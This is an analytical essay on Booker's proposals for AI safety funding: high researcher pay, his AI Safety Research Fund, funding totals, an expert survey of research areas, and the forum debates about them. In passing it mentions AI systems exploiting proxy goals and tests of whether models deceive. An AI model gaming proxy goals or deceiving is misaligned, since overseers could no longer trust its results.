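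Jack Lewars asked whether it was a problem to attract people who cared most about pay, and whether safety organisations could keep up a bidding war with a company like DeepMind. He preferred the approach of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which holds that salary should be neither the main reason people join nor the main reason they leave. Booker conceded that nobody could outbid OpenAI, since people would choose it for its prestige even if another employer paid more. But OpenAI could not hire everyone, which left plenty of talent for others. This is a considerable retreat from offering first-class flights, and it suggests that status comes largely from being at the front of the field, which a safety organisation can't achieve by offering such perks.

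Another commenter, NickLaing, asked whether one money-driven researcher at $200,000 would achieve more than two committed ones at $100,000. The plan may be even more expensive than this comparison suggests. If an organisation with ten staff on $100,000 has to raise everyone to $200,000 to attract an eleventh, its payroll goes from $1 million to $2.2 million, so the newcomer effectively costs $1.2 million. It could pay only the newcomer more, but that would cause some resentment. Booker answered that interest in AI safety had grown and much more funding might follow. He also refused to divide people into greedy and non-greedy, and expected rivalry between ambitious researchers to speed up results.

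The field may also not have been short of applicants. John Halstead wrote in the same thread that jobs in effective altruism were extremely competitive and most people struggled to get one or lived on one-year contracts. Holly Elmore said that high salaries in the San Francisco area often made up for missing benefits and low job security. Longer contracts might therefore attract some good people more cheaply than luxury would. This fits Booker's later claim that unreliable funding drives people out of safety work. His proposal makes most sense for a few exceptional researchers whom ordinary job adverts do not reach.

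The objection about value drift, a gradual move away from an organisation's original aims, is more serious. NickLaing, who admitted he had no data, speculated that a focus on money might have helped pull OpenAI, and perhaps Anthropic, towards capabilities. Jason, another commenter, said this could happen without anyone being greedy, because a lab with a huge payroll needs steady income, and customers and investors provide it more reliably than charitable grants that come mostly from one donor.

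Booker accepted the danger but thought that everyone was pushing hard on capabilities anyway. He would use money and status to attract staff to existing organisations, but would not fund someone interested only in status to start a new one. He still worried that such people could slowly displace an organisation's leaders. To guard against this, he proposed giving senior safety researchers enough prestige to act as gatekeepers, much as a young physicist who wants fame still has to convince senior physicists. This might stop bad research from earning respect, but it does little about Jason's problem, because organisations still need a source of money for salaries.

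### Can anyone measure alignment progress?

Booker's main answer to value drift was that funders who set clear metrics for success need not worry about why people do the work. He gave interpretability as an example. He conceded that other areas of alignment are harder to measure, but thought they still contained sub-problems whose solutions people could demonstrate.

For some results this is plausible. If a researcher claims that a certain pattern of activity inside a model represents the belief that the user is a child, other people can suppress the pattern and check whether the model's answers change as predicted. Mathematical proofs are similar, because their validity doesn't depend on their author's motives. But a proof about AI is only useful if its assumptions fit real systems, and explaining a thousand patterns correctly doesn't rule out a dangerous one among the rest. Researchers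 paid by the number of patterns they explain would have good reason to pick the easy ones.

Scores for safe behaviour have a different weakness, which is that they can depend heavily on the task, as Mythos Preview's did in the team experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues. A funder who rewarded improvement on only one task could be misled about progress. Booker's worry about proxy goals in his consensus proposal also applies here, since ambitious people can exploit a proxy just as an AI can.

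His gatekeepers could catch some of this, but if he relies on them, he can no longer claim that motives stop mattering once the metrics are in place. Senior researchers would judge quality, and newcomers would learn to please them. A forum discussion titled *Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field* raises the worry that people already choose research that impresses their peers, such as ever more elaborate work on extinction risk, over the dull work of lobbying in Washington. More prestige could make this worse.

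The plan is also hard to reconcile with Booker's case for strategy. Comparisons of research agendas and agreements between governments are hard to score, so high pay for measurable results would draw people away from the work he considered most neglected. Prizes for well-defined technical problems would be a safer use of his idea than high salaries across the field. Funders pay prizes only after someone produces a result that others can check, and prizes do not commit an organisation to a payroll that it may later need commercial revenue to cover.

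## The AI Safety Research Fund and the dispute over funding gaps

In 2025 Booker started the AI Safety Research Fund to raise money from people outside effective altruism and grant it to safety researchers and new organisations. He described the plan in a prospectus and in a listing on Manifund, where several commenters doubted that the field needed another fund.

Booker already knew the existing funders as an applicant. Writing as Prometheus, he recalled quitting a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, to spend a year learning alignment research. ChatGPT came out two months later, and the obscure field he had looked forward to joining became crowded. Safety organisations that rejected him usually told him they had received 400 to 700 applications for the job. Yet he thought fewer than 1,000 people worked on alignment full time, and perhaps only 300.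 He no longer called the field extremely neglected, but the number of jobs had not grown as fast as interest. A commenter answered that many important topics still had fewer than five people seriously working on them.

One would expect a surplus of applicants if money were short, but also if the field lacked experienced managers and mentors, which other commenters in the thread named as bottlenecks. Donations would take much longer to fix a shortage of managers and mentors.

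### Few donors and slow decisions

Booker complained mainly that a few donors supply most of the money, so many projects lose funding at once if one donor fails or changes its mind. He cited the FTX Future Fund, which ended when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in 2022. He also cited Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which had stopped funding certain kinds of work. He suspected that relying on so few people had made the field conform to their ideas. A commenter on one of the Prometheus posts complained that funders favoured agendas endorsed by Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures on its grants.

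Applicants also faced long waits and unclear criteria. According to the AI Safety Research Fund prospectus, some funders promised an answer in four weeks but took more than five months on average. Booker had heard of people leaving for capabilities research as a result, and thought this hidden loss was probably larger than the visible one.

Some of his examples are easier to check. AI Safety Camp had almost closed, and Lighthaven, a venue for AI safety events, had struggled for years to raise money. The Long-Term Future Fund had turned down Apart Research, a non-profit that trains safety researchers, because the fund was short of money. Open Philanthropy had not answered Apart in the expected time. But Manifund lists a $100,000 grant to keep Apart going from June 2025, so an existing funding channel filled part of Apart's gap. A delay can still do damage, since staff may leave before the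 money arrives.

Booker's last complaint was that a software engineer earning $100,000 to $300,000 a year had no obvious way to donate. Two funds took donations online, but he thought their focus on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, put most people off. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it. There were also some easy ways to give. A commenter on *Map of AI Safety v2*, an online guide to the field's organisations, made a small donation after reading the site's donation guide, which suggested giving to a fund.

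### How much money safety research receives

In the prospectus, Booker compared a projected $360 billion for AI capabilities in 2025 with $110–130 million a year for safety, a ratio of 2,800 to 1. The ratio is correct for the top of the safety range, but he gave no source for either number.

The safety figure was too low for 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the EA Forum, gives rough estimates for the main funders. The table leaves out two small funds that would add about $13 million. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy.

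| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Major donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | A Swiss non-profit that also invests |
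| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | Various donors |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M | A training organisation's grant programme |
| Total | $541M | $1,780M | |

The 2025 total is more than four times the top of Booker's range, although it may count some grants twice. His figure might have been closer for an earlier year, because Longview alone more than doubled its giving between 2024 and 2025. If safety funding is $541 million, his ratio falls to about 670 to 1.

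Even the corrected ratio compares different kinds of spending. A sum as large as $360 billion almost certainly includes data centres and chips, many of which serve paying customers, while the safety figure leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Donors also can't use the ratio to judge whether another dollar would be useful, because a safety project that needs $50,000 needs that amount whether companies spend $36 billion or $360 billion.

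The figures are much stronger evidence for Booker's complaint about concentration. Coefficient Giving provided about three-quarters of the 2025 total, and the three largest funders account for 90% of the digest's forecast for 2026.

### What the expert survey measured

Booker's main evidence of unmet need was *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 rated at least one of 105 technical research areas. For each area they rated, they scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

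O'Brien and colleagues ranked areas by multiplying their average scores for importance and tractability. The top area was forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). But only three people rated its importance and four its tractability, so one different answer could have changed its rank. They said the 15 areas they listed as most promising scored at least 4 on both questions, but two scored 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability.

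Booker's prospectus presents several of these areas as "critical funding gaps", including tests of whether AI models will deceive or will help with biological or chemical weapons. The survey had no question about how much money each area already received. Its tractability question comes closest to measuring a gap, since a respondent who thought an area was well funded should have doubted that $10 million more would help. But a donor also needs to know whether another funder is about to fund the area. O'Brien and colleagues noted that Open Philanthropy had already granted $25 million for testing AI agents on real-world tasks and planned to spend $40 million across 21 research topics, including hidden dangerous behaviour in models.

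There is a little direct evidence of a funding shortage. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main bottleneck. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that this work was underfunded relative to its importance. That may well be right, but five comments are weak support for starting a fund.

Booker also overstated the survey's findings. In the AI Safety Research Fund listing, he wrote that the institute had surveyed researchers and found three bottlenecks: inadequate resources, too few skilled researchers and uncertainty about priorities. O'Brien and colleagues had listed these in their introduction as reasons for running the survey. Booker then told a commenter that the survey listed lack of funds as a critical bottleneck, presenting their assumption as an expert finding.

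### How the fund would work

People could give as little as $10 a month, and the fund would choose the recipients. Donations would be tax-deductible through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives money for a project that lacks charitable status. Booker first named Anti Entropy as the sponsor, and later the Institute for Education, Research, and Scholarships.

Applicants would start with a short form meant to rule out obvious rejections quickly. Those who passed would fill in a longer one, with less detail required for grants of up to $20,000. The fund guaranteed an answer by a stated deadline. It would raise money, set priorities, look for applicants and make decisions in separate periods, so that a small staff could concentrate on one job at a time. A board of advisers would approve or reject grants. These arrangements should have reduced delays, but with separate periods,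 somebody who needs money urgently may have to wait for the next round.

Booker rejected the usual estimates of cost-effectiveness because he thought funders often used meaningless calculations to justify what they already believed. He wanted to invest as angel investors do, backing many risky projects in the hope that a few would succeed spectacularly. He would judge the portfolio as a whole by how much research it produced, how many others built on that research, and what new understanding resulted.

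This approach needs many grants. If each $20,000 grant has an independent 2% chance of a major success, fifty grants, costing $1 million, have a 64% chance of producing at least one, but five grants, costing $100,000, have only a 10% chance. A fund with $100,000 would therefore probably have no major success to show donors even if it chose well. Judging only the whole portfolio also makes it harder to notice which kinds of grant are failing. And Booker would still have to decide whether one applicant deserved $20,000 more than another, which involves a rough estimate of costs and benefits whether or not he writes it down.

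He also built a small demonstration of a donor map. The map was meant to divide alignment into subfields that laypeople could understand, and to list the researchers the fund wanted to support in each. Donors could then give to a particular researcher or subfield. This might make a difficult field more inviting, but it conflicts with the portfolio idea because donors may prefer whatever is easiest to explain.

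Booker's list of overlooked work included agent foundations (mathematical theory about how agents reason and choose), AI modelled on the brain, multi-agent safety and new forms of interpretability. He named three initial recipients. Aether, a small group studying the safety of AI agents, had $200,000 to last until December 2025. Samuel Gélineau wanted to check neural networks for safety the way programming tools check code for certain errors before it runs. Sandy Fraser worked on controlling how models represent concepts internally. Aether's subject is close to the monitoring of AI agents, which ranked fourth in the survey. Gélineau's idea is less likely to work.

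The fund needed $25,000 in pledges to begin and had a goal of $100,000, which is 1% of the sum in the survey's question about a single research area. Booker planned to make the first grants in October 2025, publish an impact report that December, and later raise over $1 million a year. The prospectus marks the opening to donations in September 2025 as completed, but not the first grants or the report, and it gives no total for money raised. Neither the 2026 funder digest nor Booker's current Manifund biography mentions the fund. It may have made small grants without publicity, but it does not seem to have become a significant funder.

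### The debate on Manifund

Marcus Abramovitch asked Booker which funding gaps remained after Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and others, and which donors were willing to give but not yet giving. On the gaps, Booker cited the survey and the cases of AI Safety Camp, Lighthaven and Apart. On donors, he thought there was too much "whale hunting" for billionaires. He hoped to reach wealthy people who were worried about AI but had few connections to the field, and later to run grassroots campaigns. He named no donors, although he claimed in the prospectus that many prominent venture capitalists were interested.

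Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked why donors should trust Booker over existing funds or their own judgement, and whether he had a record of making grants. Booker replied that he was betting the fund could multiply donations tenfold by reaching new people, and was not promising better decisions. He called this a guess, and said the potential could grow to a hundred or even a thousand times current funding if AI kept improving.

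Increasing annual funding tenfold from $120 million would require about $1.1 billion more a year, equivalent to 9 million people giving $10 a month or 108,000 people giving $10,000 a year. A thousandfold increase would mean $120 billion a year, a third of what Booker thought companies were spending on capabilities. An unrelated public fundraiser called The Fund for AI Safety had raised $120 in total. It may have had almost no publicity, but it shows that giving people a way to donate is not enough to attract donors.

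Booker's reply to Nanda is still a good one if enough of the money is new. Suppose that a share n of donations would not otherwise have gone to AI safety, and that the fund's grants do q times as much good per dollar as those of existing funds. A new dollar then gains q, while a dollar diverted from an existing fund gains q − 1. The average gain is

n × q + (1 − n) × (q − 1) = n + q − 1

If the fund's grants are 70% as good as other funders', it does more good than harm as long as more than 30% of its money is new. Fundraising costs would raise that threshold.

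Anton Makiievskyi suggested that Booker become a Manifund regrantor, someone who gets a budget from a funder to award as grants. Booker was open to this but thought Manifund was hard to scale up and was not trying to reach his donors. Chris Leong thought regranting would be a good way to test Booker's fit and build credibility if the fund ran into difficulty. Booker later worried that regranting would push him to impress other regrantors instead of funding what was most needed. But his own fund would have exposed him to similar pressure from donors and advisers, and a few public grants would have given him the track record Nanda asked about.

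Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, made the most detailed case against the plan. He preferred to strengthen the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM), which had the same grantmakers as the Long-Term Future Fund but did not focus only on longtermism. Booker feared that ARM would also have too few staff. Kidd shared this fear, but asked why a new fund would not run short of money and good grantmakers too. He suggested that Booker first find out what was limiting ARM and help fix it. If ARM lacked money, Booker could build something like The Life You Can Save, which encourages the public to give to recommended charities. If nobody could fix ARM, Booker could try regranting before starting a fund.

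Booker replied that he had already contacted ARM. Its staff had encouraged creating new funds and told him to ask about working together once they had settled their strategy. ARM Fund's *Grants* page describes the fund as actively supporting projects, but it lists only earlier grants that the team had recommended for the Long-Term Future Fund, so Booker had some reason to complain about the fund's slow public start.

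Kidd's suggestion of a donation-promotion body is hard to beat. In the formula above, such a body has q = 1 because it sends people to existing funds, so its average gain is n. If both organisations attract the same donors, Kidd's does more good unless Booker's grants are at least as good as those of experienced grantmakers. Booker's plan could still do more good if an independent fund attracted more new people, or if existing funds had too few staff to spend the extra money well. Booker suggested both, but had evidence mainly for the second.

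### Funding since 2025

Booker thought billions of dollars could be flowing into AI safety in 2027. That now looks realistic, since the funder digest expected about $1.8 billion in 2026 alone. The digest's total is rough, partly because it reached its $350 million figure for Longview by doubling Longview's growth over the first half of the year. But *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, based on an attempt to map the whole field in spring 2026, also describes an "incoming flood" of money.

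Even more money may follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledged money could go to causes other than AI safety. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to intended charitable spending, much of it initially aimed at making the arrival of advanced AI go well.

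Booker was therefore roughly right about the scale of new funding but probably wrong about who would supply it. He expected new donors from outside the usual circles, but most of the increase comes from a few very rich people and institutions. This has strengthened his argument about independence. He complained in the prospectus that most safety funders had deep connections to AI companies, and the OpenAI Foundation's money comes from its stake in OpenAI. A researcher who wants to criticise OpenAI may reasonably hesitate to depend on that money.

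Governments are another source of funding. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has assembled £27 million for alignment research and announced its first 60 grantees. This spreads funding decisions more widely, although £5.6 million of the total came from OpenAI. Booker had also doubted the future of the Frontier Model Forum's similarly named *AI Safety Fund*, which is financed mostly by AI companies, because its administrator was closing. The Forum, an industry body, took over running it, and its December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients.

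The new Transformative AI Fund resembles Booker's plan most closely. EA Funds gave it a full-time head and an initial $1 million or so, and it accepts donations of any size. It mostly makes grants below $150,000 to new projects, and it promises fast answers and quarterly reports. Like Booker, its staff expect a few great successes to make up for many failures. They argue that organisations able to use money are now scarcer than money, and that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens.

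This supports Booker's claim that early projects need small, dependable grants. Manifund and BlueDot, which both make quick grants, together expected to give about $10 million in 2026, less than 1% of the digest's total. But it also supports Kidd, because an established organisation could reform its own fund and hire full-time staff, while Booker first had to find a sponsor and donors and build a reputation.

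### Which research Booker now considers neglected

In a later post under the name Prometheus, Booker argued that most safety research is irrelevant to superintelligence. He expected AI systems to become better at AI research than any human and then to design successors that may not be language models or even neural networks, so methods for making today's models safe might not work on them. He saw only three routes that would give humanity a good chance of surviving without relying on luck.

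The first route is to have AI systems align their successors, which Booker thought should be the core goal of every major AI company. He worried that small errors in values would build up over many generations. The second is a general theory of intelligent agents that would hold for any design and build on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He thought very few people still worked on this. One of them was Cole Wyeth, an adviser to his fund. The third is strict government control, with either a complete halt or an official check on each new generation of AI. He thought most policy groups asked for too little because they feared seeming extreme.

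If Booker is right, much of the survey he used to raise money recommends the wrong work to donors, since it favoured practical tests of current models over theory. But he seems to have defined useful research too narrowly, because his first route depends on work with current models. Somebody has to find out whether the first AIs that do research are honest before trusting them to align anything, and Booker accepted that interpretability might help with this. Governments could also use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide when to refuse permission for the next system.

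He also proposed paying people afterwards for helping humanity survive. A decentralised organisation would wait until people agreed that AGI or superintelligence existed and that humanity had come through safely. It would then identify and reward the researchers, organisations and donors that had contributed most. The recipients would be alive to collect, which avoids a problem with betting on extinction. However, somebody has to commit the money now, and it would be extremely difficult to work out who prevented a disaster that never happened. One commenter doubted that such an organisation would last long enough. Another had spent about two years trying to set up a similar system but could not find anyone to fund the rewards after FTX collapsed.

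Booker asked other forum users what AI safety needed most that nobody was doing, to help him decide what to work on. He also wrote a satirical story about how people answer that question. In it, a man asks for kindling and receives an elephant, because elephants are interesting and will burn if they get hot enough. The man who brought it says his surveys of the tribe show that elephant combustibility is "extremely neglected". Dry leaves would work, but nobody finds them interesting, and others arrive with a python and a giraffe. They combine their projects into a new science, but nobody has a spark hot enough to light any of the animals.
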